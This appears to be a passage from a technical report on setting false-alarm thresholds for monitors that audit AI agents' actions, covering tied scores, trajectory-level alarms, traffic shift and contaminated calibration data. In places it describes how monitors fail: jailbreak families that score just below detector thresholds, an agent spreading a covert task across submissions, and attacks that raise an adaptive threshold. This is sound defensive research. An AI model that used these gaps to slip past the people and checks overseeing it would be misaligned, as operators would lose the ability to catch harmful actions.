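The generalised Pareto fit uses only benign scores, so it can't estimate how many harmful actions a stricter threshold would catch. Parametric ROC curves also extrapolate the true positive rate, by assuming a distribution shape for both benign and harmful scores. They come from signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s. Medical statisticians use them to draw a smooth curve through the few points available when radiologists rate scans on a short scale.

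The binormal model assumes that benign and harmful scores both follow normal distributions, possibly after a transform that keeps their order. The bilogistic model assumes logistic distributions, which have heavier tails. Each turns the ROC curve into a straight line on a suitable scale:

binormal: Φ⁻¹(TPR) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(FPR)

bilogistic: logit(TPR) = a + b × logit(FPR)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a share p of a standard normal distribution falls below, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The intercept a grows with the distance between the two groups, and the slope b is the spread of the benign scores divided by that of the harmful ones. Two measured points determine the line.

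Suppose a monitor catches 94% of harmful test actions at an FPR of 10% and 70% at an FPR of 1%. Both models can fit these points exactly, but their predictions differ at lower FPRs:

| FPR | TPR, binormal | TPR, bilogistic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 94% |
| 1% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 41% | 27% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 6% |

In the million-action deployment, the binormal curve predicts that the staff will find a catastrophic action about every 50 days, and the bilogistic curve predicts about every 180 days. The difference comes from the benign tail. A normal tail thins so quickly that a small increase in the threshold removes most false alarms, whereas a logistic tail requires a larger increase, which excludes more of the harmful actions.

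An evaluator could compare the two models at an FPR of 0.1%, which requires far fewer benign scores than 0.01%. With 100 harmful test actions, their predictions of 41% and 27% are about three standard errors apart. This would show which model extrapolates better over one factor of ten, but that model could still fail at 0.01%.

The binormal curve can also give implausible results at low FPRs. If benign scores vary more than harmful ones, b is above 1 and the curve falls below chance at low enough FPRs. With a = 2 and b = 1.6, the AUROC is 0.86, but the predicted TPR is lower than the FPR at every FPR below about 0.04%. Auditing at an FPR of 0.01% would then find fewer catastrophic actions than auditing the same number of randomly chosen actions. A real monitor could behave this way, but a curve fitted to points at FPRs of 1% and 10% is poor evidence that it does.

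### Using a fitted threshold

Extrapolation is easiest to justify when the operator has to choose a threshold before enough data exists. A small deployment with 5,000 actions a day takes four days to collect 20,000 scores and about a month to collect 160,000. If the monitor abstains in the meantime, nobody audits the deployment's actions. A threshold taken from the highest few scores depends on chance, and a fit uses 200 scores instead of two. The fit also lets the operator estimate how many more alarms a slightly lower threshold would produce.

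The objection to extrapolating is that its precision comes from an assumption the available data cannot properly test. In *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) discuss such thresholds for monitors of vehicles, robots and other physical systems, and call the result "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". They argue that validation must account for the choice of u, dependence between cases, the quality of the fit, uncertainty in σ and ξ, and changes between calibration and deployment. A confidence interval from the fit covers only the uncertainty in σ and ξ.

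If a fitted threshold in the million-action deployment flags 300 actions on the first day instead of 100, the operator will notice and can raise it. An operator can therefore use a fitted threshold provisionally and replace it once there are enough benign scores to set one by rank. An extrapolated TPR is much harder to correct. Distinguishing a TPR of 20% from one of 6% would require dozens of catastrophic actions. At one every ten days, collecting them would take more than a year, even if the staff eventually learned of every one the monitor missed.

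## Tied scores and repeated alarm opportunities

Setting a threshold by rank assumes that the operator can place it anywhere in the score distribution and that each alarm concerns a single action. Many monitors meet neither assumption. A language model that answers in whole numbers gives thousands of actions the same score, and an alarm often interrupts a trajectory that may have had hundreds of chances to trigger it.

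### Scores too coarse for the budget

Suppose the monitor in the million-action deployment scores each action with a whole number from 0 to 100 and assigns the top score to 1% of benign actions, or about 10,000 a day. A threshold of 100 sends all of these to audit and any higher threshold sends none, so no threshold produces the 100 flags that the staff can review. The lowest FPR above zero that this monitor can reach is 1%, the share of benign actions at its top score. A larger calibration set would measure that share more precisely but would not lower it.

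Some models cluster their scores more than others. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), four language models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while two Qwen models gave mostly scores near 10.

When scores tie, the result depends on whether the rule flags only scores above the threshold or also scores equal to it. The order-statistic rule flags only scores strictly above the calibration score it selects. Here it would select 100 and flag nothing, so the cap would hold. Gao points out that ties make the rule's bound conservative rather than invalid. If the code also flagged scores equal to the threshold, it would flag 1% of benign actions, a hundred times the cap.

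*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) simulates fraud against AI agents that make payments, for example by sellers who charge more than they quoted. Srivastava and Paul scored sessions, each a sequence of one agent's actions, and used clean sessions to set a threshold for blocking, with a budget of 1%. Many clean sessions shared the highest risk score, so the only threshold that kept the rate strictly under 1% lay above every score and would have blocked nothing. They instead accepted a threshold that could exceed the budget. In three replications with new agents, traffic and thresholds, the system blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5% of clean test sessions. A lower threshold sent sessions to review, with a budget of 10% that they did not allow it to exceed. The review rates were 6.5%, 7.6% and 7.2%.

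The monitors in *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) kept to their false-alarm budget, and many never raised an alarm. They predict whether an agent is about to fail its task, so a false alarm is an alarm on a run that succeeds. The main monitor is a neural network whose scores rarely tie. The paper also tests finite automata, which sort every history of steps into a few states and give all histories in a state the same risk score. Of 48 automata trained directly on agent runs, 25 raised no alarm on any test run at a nominal 10% false-alarm budget.

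Tied scores prevented alarms in a related set of automata built from the neural network's event categories. For WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, the calibration set had 136 successful runs, and the rule allowed at most 12 of them above the threshold. In each automaton, 15 to 62 of these runs reached the highest-risk state, so the threshold had to be above the highest risk, and no run could trigger an alarm. The automata still ranked cases well, with 90% to 97% of the neural network's area under the precision–recall curve.

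A small excess is enough to cause this. In one automaton for SkillsBench, another benchmark, 36 of 301 successful runs (12%) reached the top state, and the monitor raised no alerts. On this benchmark, increasing the automata from about a dozen states to around a hundred reduced the number that never alerted from 13 of 24 to one, with little change in ranking quality.

Rounding can also cause tied scores to be mishandled, even when the threshold rule is correct. Huang and colleagues set each threshold at the next number a computer can represent above the selected calibration score. Their original code compared scores in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounded away this increment and let tied scores trigger alerts. This made false-alarm and detection rates too high in several runs until they switched to 64-bit arithmetic.

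### Ways to break ties and what they cost

The Neyman–Pearson lemma handles ties with a random draw. In the version given by *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems*, the best rule flags every case above the threshold t and flags a case exactly at t with a fixed probability γ. To meet a cap of α,

γ = (α − share of benign actions above t) / share of benign actions at t

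In the example, no action scores above 100 and 1% of benign actions score exactly 100, so γ is 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01. The staff audit a random 100 of the 10,000 tied actions. If 60% of catastrophic actions also score 100, the staff audit one in a hundred of those, so the TPR is 0.6% and they find a catastrophic action about every 1,670 days. This is 60 times as often as if they audited random actions from all traffic.

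Random draws lower the TPR less when the ties are smaller. Suppose 0.004% of benign actions score 100 and 0.03% score 99. Then γ is 0.2 at a threshold of 99, and the staff audit all 40 benign actions that score 100 and about 60 of the 300 that score 99. If 20% of catastrophic actions score 100 and another 30% score 99, the TPR is 26%.

The draw among tied actions has to be random. A program that sorts the day's actions by score and keeps tied actions in order of arrival would fill the audit queue with 100 actions from the first 15 minutes, and auditors would never check an agent that caused harm in the afternoon.

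Finer scores can order the tied actions instead. The simplest method is to ask the monitor for a number from 0 to 1,000, but this can change the scores as well as their spacing. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), 14.2% of a language model's ratings moved by more than 10 points out of 100 from its five-point-scale ratings when only the number range changed. The operator would have to recalibrate the monitor, and the model might still favour a few round numbers.

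A second method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible answer. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) gives the usual formula:

score = Σ p(y) × y, summed over the possible answers y

Suppose a monitor's most likely score for each of two actions is 100. For the first action, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to a score of 100 and 0.1 to a score of 90, so the expected score is 99. For the second, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the expected score is 96. The two actions tie on their most likely scores but not on their expected scores. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that reducing the distribution to a single answer loses information that the mean can preserve.

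Tests on ordinary grading tasks support this. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that taking the most likely answer produced more ties than any other method, and that continuous scores were more accurate. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), a method for aggregating such scores, the mean rank correlation was 0.26 with whole-number scores, 0.31 with probability-weighted scores and 0.37 with both. Neither result concerns the top 0.01% of scores. Probability weighting needs almost no extra computation, but the model's provider must reveal the probabilities. If the monitor assigns nearly all its probability to a score of 100 for each of the 10,000 tied actions, their order will depend on differences too small to mean much.

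Repeated sampling can break ties without access to the monitor's probabilities. Suppose a tied benign action scores 100 in 90% of fresh samples and a tied harmful one in 99%. After 44 more samples of each, about 97 of the 10,000 tied benign actions and 64% of the tied harmful ones will have scored 100 every time. This takes 440,000 extra monitor calls a day, compared with 44 million if the operator resampled all actions. If harmful and benign actions were equally likely to score 100 again, resampling would be no better than choosing among the tied actions at random.

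The operator could also have a second monitor rank the tied actions, at a cost of 10,000 calls a day. It needs an FPR of 1% within that group, and the operator must calibrate it on tied benign actions, because these already look suspicious and will probably trigger more false alarms than ordinary traffic. A 95% guarantee takes 299 of them, or about 30,000 benign actions before the first monitor's selection. If the second monitor catches half of the tied harmful actions at that FPR, the options compare as follows:

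| Treatment of tied actions | Benign flags a day | TPR | Extra monitor calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all | 10,000 | 60% | 0 |
| Flag none | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Random draw | 100 | 0.6% | 0 |
| 44 more samples each | 97 | 39% | 440,000 |
| Second monitor | 100 | 30% | 10,000 |

### How false alarms compound

The alarm unit is the thing on which one alarm spends audit effort. It can be an action, a trajectory or a task. Suppose the million daily actions form 2,000 trajectories of 500 actions each, and any flagged action pauses the whole trajectory. Each benign action has a probability p of a false alarm, so it passes without one with probability 1 − p. If the n actions in a trajectory are independent, they all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, and therefore

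trajectory-level FPR = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With an action-level FPR (p) of 0.01% and 500 actions per trajectory (n), the monitor would pause 4.9% of benign trajectories, or about 98 a day. This share rises with trajectory length, from 0.5% for 50 actions to 39% for 5,000.

Actions in the same trajectory are rarely independent. Gao gives bounds that hold regardless:

p ≤ trajectory-level FPR ≤ min(1, n × p)

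A trajectory raises an alarm at least as often as any one of its actions does, which gives the lower bound. The probability of at least one alarm can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of the separate alarms, which gives the upper bound. Here the bounds are 0.01% and 5%. The monitor flags an average of 100 benign actions a day in every case, but they may be spread over 100 trajectories or concentrated in a few. If each affected trajectory contains 25 flagged actions, the monitor pauses four a day, or 0.2% of all trajectories.

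Running several detectors on the same case has a similar effect. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of clean sessions, together flagged 47% of them. The formula gives 52% for independent detectors. Srivastava and Paul therefore applied the budget to the combined score.

Coarse scores make the problem worse. If each benign action independently has a 1% chance of scoring 100, 99.3% of benign trajectories contain at least one such action. A monitor that scores each trajectory by its highest-scoring action would then give almost all of them the same score.

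Whether to flag single actions or whole trajectories depends on what the auditor reads. If the staff can review 100 whole trajectories a day, they can audit 5% of the day's 2,000. Flagging actions separately could waste most of that capacity, because 100 flags might come from only four trajectories. If the staff instead have time to check 100 actions a day, and reading a trajectory takes ten times as long as checking an action, they can review only ten trajectories, so the monitor can flag only 0.5% of them.

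Repeated chances to raise an alarm can also make detection look better than it is, because a false alarm on a harmless step counts as a catch if the trajectory later turns harmful. Pramod and colleagues count a catch only if the first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the execution of the harmful goal. The median window was ten messages long when a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and two when a tool's output contained a malicious instruction. For split requests, all their monitors were poor at placing the first flag inside the window.

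### Maximum, mean or running total

A trajectory-level alarm needs one score for the whole trajectory. The maximum action score works well for detecting a single catastrophic action, which barely changes the mean. Suppose scores range from 1 to 10 and benign actions average 2, with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are independent, the mean over 500 actions has a standard deviation of about 0.045. Replacing an average action with one that scores 10 raises the mean by only 0.016, well within ordinary variation.

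The mean works better than the maximum when harm is spread over many steps. If fifty actions score 4 instead of 2, the mean rises by 0.2, or more than four standard deviations. The maximum would probably not change, because some benign actions also score above 4. A sum ranks trajectories of equal length in the same order as the mean, but it tends to give longer trajectories higher scores. A benign trajectory of 600 actions would total about 1,200, compared with 1,100 for the harmful one.

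A running total can pick out a burst of moderately suspicious actions:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + S_t − d)

Here S_t is the latest score and d is an allowance slightly above the benign average. If d is 3, an ordinary action lowers the total by 1 on average, though the total never falls below zero, and an action that scores 4 raises it by 1. Fifty actions in a row that score 4 bring the total to about 50. If the same fifty are scattered among ordinary actions, the total keeps falling back towards zero, and the mean is the better measure.

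Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a covert task over several code submissions. Showing monitors more of the history did not help, and only a monitor that tracked growing suspicion caught the agent.

Accumulating evidence may also be the only affordable approach when each action matters little. In the payment data that Srivastava and Paul used, the median payment was $0.007, so a review at an assumed $1 would cost 143 times as much as the payment. They conclude that a person should examine an agent once enough evidence has built up against it. The logs also limit how evidence can be grouped, because they identified the agent for every payment but the session for only 0.47% of them. However, a new agent has no history, and a patient fraudster can gradually shift what counts as normal.

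### Calibrating on whole units

The operator has to calibrate the same score that will trigger the alarm. If the alarm depends on a trajectory's highest score, each benign calibration trajectory contributes only that score, as in Huang and colleagues' calibration. The order-statistic rule then applies to the list of maxima. It remains valid however strongly the actions within a trajectory depend on each other, as long as the trajectories are independent and resemble future ones.

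Treating individual actions as independent can invalidate the guarantee even when the alarm unit is an action. Suppose one benign trajectory in 500 is an authorised security test, with 25 of its 500 actions above the true threshold for a 0.01% FPR, and no other benign action scores that high. An operator collects 30,000 actions, which would be enough for a 95% guarantee if they were independent, but they come from only 60 trajectories. There is an 89% chance that none of these is a security test, in which case even the highest calibration score is below the true threshold and the FPR exceeds the cap. The guarantee was supposed to limit the chance of exceeding the cap to 5%.

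For the same reason, an evaluator should not split one trajectory's actions between the calibration and test sets. If both sets included actions from the same security test, the threshold would seem to work well on the test set but could still fail on the next security test. When an agent retries tasks, several trajectories may share one task, in which case the task may be the right unit. Gao, for example, counts ten attempts at one task as a single unit.

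Evaluations that share data can also exceed a budget together by chance. Huang and colleagues trained 18 neural monitors for τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, and all of them exceeded the 10% budget on test runs. Their average rates for the different prediction periods ranged from 10.8% to 13.1%. All 18 monitors shared one calibration set and one test set, each with 718 successful runs. Sampling error in two sets of that size can account for a difference of about three percentage points, so the 18 results are closer to a single chance result than to 18 separate failures.

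Counting whole trajectories makes strict caps slower to certify. Certifying with 95% confidence that the monitor interrupts at most 5% of benign trajectories requires 59 of them, which take less than an hour to collect at 2,000 trajectories a day. A 1% cap requires 299, which take less than four hours, and a 0.01% cap requires 29,956, which take 15 days.

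## When benign traffic differs from the calibration data

Benign actions stop resembling the calibration set when a company gives its agents a new kind of task, connects a new tool or replaces the underlying model. The number of flags may then double or triple while the average score hardly changes.

### Why the tail moves more than the average

Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution, and a change in the agents' work raises every score by half a standard deviation. An operator who keeps the old thresholds would see these changes:

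| Share of benign actions above the threshold before | Share after | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 1.4 times |
| 5% | 12.6% | 2.5 times |
| 0.01% | 0.064% | 6.4 times |

In the million-action deployment, if benign scores rose by half a standard deviation, the staff would receive about 640 benign flags a day instead of 100. If the scores fell by the same amount, the staff would receive about 12, and most of the audit budget would go unused.

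The increase grows with the threshold because a normal tail thins faster the further out it goes. An exponential tail thins at a constant rate, so the same shift would multiply the number of flags by 1.65 at every high threshold.

The tail can also change when most scores stay the same. Suppose database migrations become 0.5% of the million daily actions, and 4% of them score above the threshold. They add 200 flags a day, raising the total from 100 to 300. If migrations score on average one point higher than other actions on a scale from 1 to 10, the overall mean rises by only 0.005.

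Changes in format alone can greatly affect how often a detector flags benign inputs. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, which is text planted to redirect a language model. One detector flagged 72% of benign inputs wrapped in JSON and 92% of those with a prefix resembling an instruction.

A new threshold solves the problem only if the monitor still ranks harmful cases above benign ones. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a backdoor detector that meets this condition. It measures how often a language model accepts words drafted for it. The average acceptance rate on clean prompts ranged from 0.68 for news summaries to 0.83 for mathematics problems, so one threshold could not suit both. Prompts that triggered a backdoor still had much lower average rates than clean prompts of any type.

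*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) gives an example where the ranking fails too. It tested probes on two safety benchmarks that combine images and text. Thresholds set for a 5% FPR on one benchmark produced an FPR of up to 79.5% on the other. New thresholds brought the FPR back to between 4.2% and 5.1%, which is unsurprising because they were set and tested on the same benign examples. But even with new thresholds, the transferred probes caught much less than probes trained on the target benchmark.

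### Jailbreak detectors on real-user prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Four of the detectors use a model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's representation at successive layers with those of 1,600 benign and malicious reference prompts.
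- GradSafe compares gradients, which measure how the model's output would change if its parameters changed.
- HiddenDetect analyses the model's hidden states.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the same reference prompts as MTK.

A fifth detector, windowed perplexity, measures how improbable the prompt's text is. The researchers ran all five detectors with four chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and twelve attack families: SAA, Zulu, AutoDAN, nanoGCG, DrAttack, IJP, JailJudge, PAIR, TAP and three versions of PAP.

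They first set each threshold for a 5% FPR using 200 curated instructions from the Dolly dataset, and measured the FPR on 500 real-user prompts from ToxicChat. They then set new thresholds using about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts. The table gives the range across the four models, with TPRs averaged over the twelve families.

| Detector | FPR with the curated 5% threshold | TPR after recalibration to 5% | TPR after recalibration to 1% |
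|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2–17.4% | 12.1–25.2% | 8.5–17.1% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain an FPR of up to about 9%, but most results were higher. On WildChat, a second set of real-user prompts, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations exceeded 5%. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower FPR than calibrating it on Dolly, so the type of prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. Dolly prompts received lower scores than real-user prompts. Dolly had also supplied some of the benign reference prompts for MTK and the probe, although the researchers kept those out of the calibration set.

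Recalibration brought MTK's FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4% but also reduced detections. The probe's average TPR on Llama-2 fell from 95% to 71%, and GradSafe's on Mistral fell from 75% to 35%. The losses varied greatly between families. Each cell below gives MTK's AUROC, followed by its TPR at the recalibrated 5% threshold.

| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.94, 11% | 0.92, 0.2% | 0.98, 100% | 0.85, 3% |
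| Zulu | 0.90, 3% | 0.98, 75% | 0.96, 69% | 0.87, 11% |
| AutoDAN | 0.97, 94% | 0.98, 96% | 0.93, 11% | 0.96, 74% |
| nanoGCG | 0.91, 43% | 0.99, 95% | 0.98, 88% | 0.99, 92% |
| DrAttack | 0.92, 58% | 0.96, 86% | 0.93, 12% | 0.96, 79% |
| IJP | 0.98, 96% | 0.98, 94% | 0.99, 94% | 0.94, 73% |
| JailJudge | 0.90, 55% | 0.98, 88% | 0.92, 55% | 0.92, 51% |
| PAIR | 0.94, 77% | 0.96, 83% | 0.98, 91% | 0.94, 73% |
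| TAP | 0.94, 80% | 0.98, 92% | 0.96, 82% | 0.95, 82% |
| PAP (GPT-3.5) | 0.95, 74% | 0.95, 68% | 0.91, 37% | 0.87, 53% |
| PAP (GPT-4) | 0.95, 68% | 0.96, 73% | 0.94, 59% | 0.87, 48% |
| PAP (Llama-2) | 0.92, 24% | 0.92, 41% | 0.86, 32% | 0.85, 27% |

In seven of the 48 cells, AUROC is at least 0.85 but MTK catches less than 20% of the attacks. The most extreme case is SAA on Llama-3, where AUROC is 0.92 but MTK catches 0.2%. If the SAA and benign scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, that AUROC would imply a TPR of about 63% at a 5% FPR. The released SAA prompts all repeat one underlying request, so the researchers built a set with 850 different requests. MTK catches 0.7% of those on Llama-3.

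The Llama-2 results show how attacks can rank so high and still escape detection. As the FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, the TPR for SAA rises from 11% to 100%, because nearly all the attacks score just below the 5% threshold. The curated threshold, with an FPR of at least 11.6%, would have caught all of them. An evaluator who tested that threshold only on curated benign prompts would have seen it catch every attack at an apparent FPR of 5%.

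Other detectors had similar gaps. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20% on at least one family of 50 or more prompts. Some failures were worse, and no threshold could have fixed them. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.09, so it usually ranked attacks below benign prompts.

At a 1% FPR, the highest average detection rate for any internal detector was 41.6%, from the probe on Llama-3. Windowed perplexity had poor averages but caught every SAA prompt on three of the models, while the internal detectors caught almost none. The million-action deployment would need a threshold a hundred times stricter than a 1% FPR.

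MTK's results also depended on its reference prompts. With the test prompts fixed, drawing a new reference set could change its TPR for SAA on Mistral from 0% to 100%. The researchers then replaced 200 of the malicious reference prompts with SAA-like ones and recalibrated. On Llama-3, the TPR for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered the TPR for SAA from 44% to 32% and the average for the others from 47% to 10%. A developer who changes the reference set to improve detection of one family therefore has to retest all the others.

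The tests used published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so a determined attacker might evade detection more often. The TPR also covers all attack prompts, including any that would not have produced a harmful answer.

### Harmful actions in the calibration logs

Calibrating on real traffic usually means using unlabelled logs. If harmful actions in the logs have high scores, they take up the ranks used to set the threshold.

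For a 0.01% target and 100,000 logged actions, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Suppose ten of the logged actions are harmful and score above all the benign ones. The threshold is then the lowest harmful score, and the average number of benign flags falls from 100 a day to at most 10. Future harmful actions that score slightly lower would escape audit, even though staff would have time to review them.

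Ten harmful actions in 100,000 is a thousand times the base rate of the million-action deployment. Independent incidents would almost never produce that many, but one compromised agent repeating a command could produce ten within minutes.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general limit. With n₀ benign and n₁ harmful calibration actions, a target of α, and an average share H of the harmful scores at or below the threshold,

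FPR ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − H)

In the example, one of the ten harmful scores is at the threshold and none is below it, so H is 0.1 and the limit is 0.001%. The limit would be 0.005% if half of the harmful scores were at or below the threshold, and almost exactly 0.01% if all of them were. Contamination this small can therefore waste much of the audit budget but can hardly overload the staff.

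Deleting the highest scores without checking them is risky. If only one of the top ten were harmful, the operator would also delete nine benign scores and nearly double the FPR. Bashari and colleagues instead propose Label-Trim, in which people label the m highest scores and remove only the harmful ones. They prove that the FPR stays close to the target if m is at most α(n + 1), which is ten labels for 100,000 logs and 100 for a million, and one day's audit budget would cover either.

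They tested the options on six image datasets with a 1% target and 50 labels. The first three columns give the average FPR at different contamination levels, and the last gives detections relative to using the contaminated data unchanged.

| Treatment | 1% contaminated | 3% contaminated | 5% contaminated | Detections at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1 |
| Delete the highest scores | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.2 |
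| Label the 50 highest scores | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Label 50 random cases and keep the benign ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Deleting the highest scores produced the most detections only because it exceeded the permitted FPR. The random sample was useless because a conformal p-value from 50 cases cannot fall below about 2%.

### Ways to respond to a shift

An operator whose traffic has shifted can respond in several ways, which differ in what they guarantee and how much data they need. The figures are for a 0.01% target.

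| Response | Guarantee | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate on recent traffic | FPR within the cap with 95% confidence, if traffic then stays the same | 29,956 independent benign scores |
| Rolling quantile | None while traffic is changing | About 160,000 recent scores for ±50% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Correct long-run share of flags under any shift | 4 million actions or far more for ±50%, depending on the step size |
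| Separate thresholds per group | FPR within the cap in each group, even if the mix of groups changes | 29,956 independent benign scores per group |
| Audit the daily top 100 | Exactly 100 audits a day | None |

The simplest response is to recalibrate, and the million-action deployment collects enough scores to do so within an hour if the scores are independent. The new guarantee holds only until benign traffic changes again. Berlin notes that changes in legitimate behaviour alter the FPR at every threshold, whatever the calibration method.

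Recalibration doesn't restore the TPR either. Suppose benign scores have risen by half a standard deviation, and harmful scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, centred on the old threshold, so the old TPR was 50%. To bring benign flags back to 100 a day, the threshold must rise by half a standard deviation, which lowers the TPR to 31%. The staff would then find a catastrophic action about every 32 days instead of every 20.

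Counting flags is an easy way to notice when recalibration is due. If a threshold normally produces 100 independent flags a day, more than 130 in a day would be very unlikely by chance. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a more general alarm, which compares the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample. The alarm detected 87% of the shifts, but these were large and mostly replaced benign prompts with harmful ones. On mixed production traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent until the alarm was recalibrated.

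Such an alarm could easily miss a change in the tail, because it measures the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. The database migrations would change that difference by at most 0.005, even though they triple the number of flags.

An operator with little new data could instead reweight the old calibration scores, giving more weight to cases that resemble current traffic. Leong found that reweighting failed without warning for three of four safety classifiers. The model that estimated the weights could separate old from new cases perfectly, so it gave every old case the same minimum weight. Compressing the data to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights helped on the one type of shift that Leong retested.

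### Rolling quantiles and adaptive conformal inference

A rolling quantile recalibrates continuously by setting the threshold from the latest scores, for example the last million. If benign scores suddenly rise by half a standard deviation, the window still contains mostly old scores, so the threshold is too low at first. The staff would receive about 225 benign flags on the first day, compared with 640 at a fixed threshold, and about 100 a day after that. A shorter window would adapt faster but estimate the tail less precisely. The window also includes any recent harmful actions, so a sustained attack can raise the threshold meant to catch it.

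Rolling windows can lag badly. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) used a window of 1,250 trading days to make prediction intervals for stock volatility, with a target error rate of 10%. For four of the twelve stocks examined, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, the error rate strayed far from 10% for long periods.

Their alternative, adaptive conformal inference, corrects the threshold after every case. Applied to a monitor, it places the threshold at the 1 − a quantile of the calibration scores and updates a after each action:

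new a = a + γ × (α − flag)

Here α is the target, flag is 1 if the monitor flagged the action and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. Each flag makes the threshold stricter, and each unflagged action relaxes it slightly.

Whatever happens to the traffic, the share of flags over T actions differs from α by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where a₁ is the starting value of a. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream.

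Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005, which kept all twelve stocks close to the target. With that step size and a 0.01% target, the formula would guarantee a flag rate within 50% of the target after about four million actions, or four days. But a single flag would lower a from 0.0001 to about −0.0049, and the monitor cannot flag anything while a is negative. Each unflagged action raises a by only 0.0000005, so the next 9,800 actions would pass whatever their scores. In steady traffic, the monitor would be unable to flag anything about 80% of the time and would still meet its guarantee.

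A step size of 0.000001 avoids this, since each flag then changes a by only 1% of its starting value. The worst-case guarantee would take 20 billion actions, or about 55 years, to reach the same precision, but ordinary shifts need much less. Adding up the updates shows that the number of flags above target equals the total fall in a divided by γ. After the half-standard-deviation shift, a must fall from 0.0001 to about 0.000012, which takes 88 extra flags. This is fewer than the rolling quantile's 125, provided the calibration set is large enough to set such a strict threshold.

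The rule also responds to true alarms. If the monitor flagged fifty harmful actions in quick succession, the value of a would fall by half and the threshold would rise when the staff most needed it to stay low. The operator can reverse those updates once auditors confirm the harm.

### Separate thresholds for each group

A pooled threshold can give very different FPRs in different kinds of traffic. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) tested detectors of machine-written text using one threshold for eight types of document, set for a target FPR of 0.1%. One detector, Fast-DetectGPT, wrongly flagged 8 of 1,000 human-written poems but none of 1,000 Wikipedia articles.

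Setting a separate threshold for each group of actions corrects this and protects against changes in the mix. If database migrations had their own 0.01% threshold, 5,000 a day would produce one benign flag every two days instead of 200 a day. But each group needs its own calibration set. Cui and colleagues also tested separate thresholds for different ranges of text length. At the method's default setting, most ranges had fewer than the 999 human texts needed for a 0.1% conformal threshold, so the detector never flagged anything in them. The method worked best with all lengths in a single group.

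A group with 1,000 actions a day would take a month to collect the 29,956 scores needed for a 0.01% cap, and a new kind of task starts with none. The operator could use the pooled threshold for small groups until those groups have enough scores.

### A fixed threshold or the daily top 100

Auditing the 100 highest-scoring actions each day needs no calibration set. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a fraud-detection system that works this way, raising 100 alerts a day. That number is based on cost and how the investigators' work is organised. The investigators' verdicts help retrain the detector as fraud changes.

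The workload stays fixed, but the effective threshold changes every day. After benign scores rise by half a standard deviation, an action that would have ranked 100th the day before ranks about 640th and is not audited. The TPR falls from 50% to 31%, the same drop as after recalibration.

With a fixed threshold, the monitor would still flag half of the catastrophic actions, but it would also flag about 640 benign ones a day. If the staff audited a random 100 of these flags each day, they would find a catastrophic action only about every 130 days. Auditing the 100 highest-scoring flags would work better, but that is the same as auditing the daily top 100. A fixed threshold preserves the TPR only if the number of audits can grow with the number of flags.

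The daily list also hides sudden changes. If a compromised agent took 300 harmful actions in a day and all scored above the usual threshold, the staff would still receive 100 cases. A fixed threshold would produce about 400 flags and could pause the agent after the first. An operator can use a fixed threshold to pause agents and count flags, and the daily ranking to choose which actions people audit.

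## Why rare harmful actions fall below the threshold

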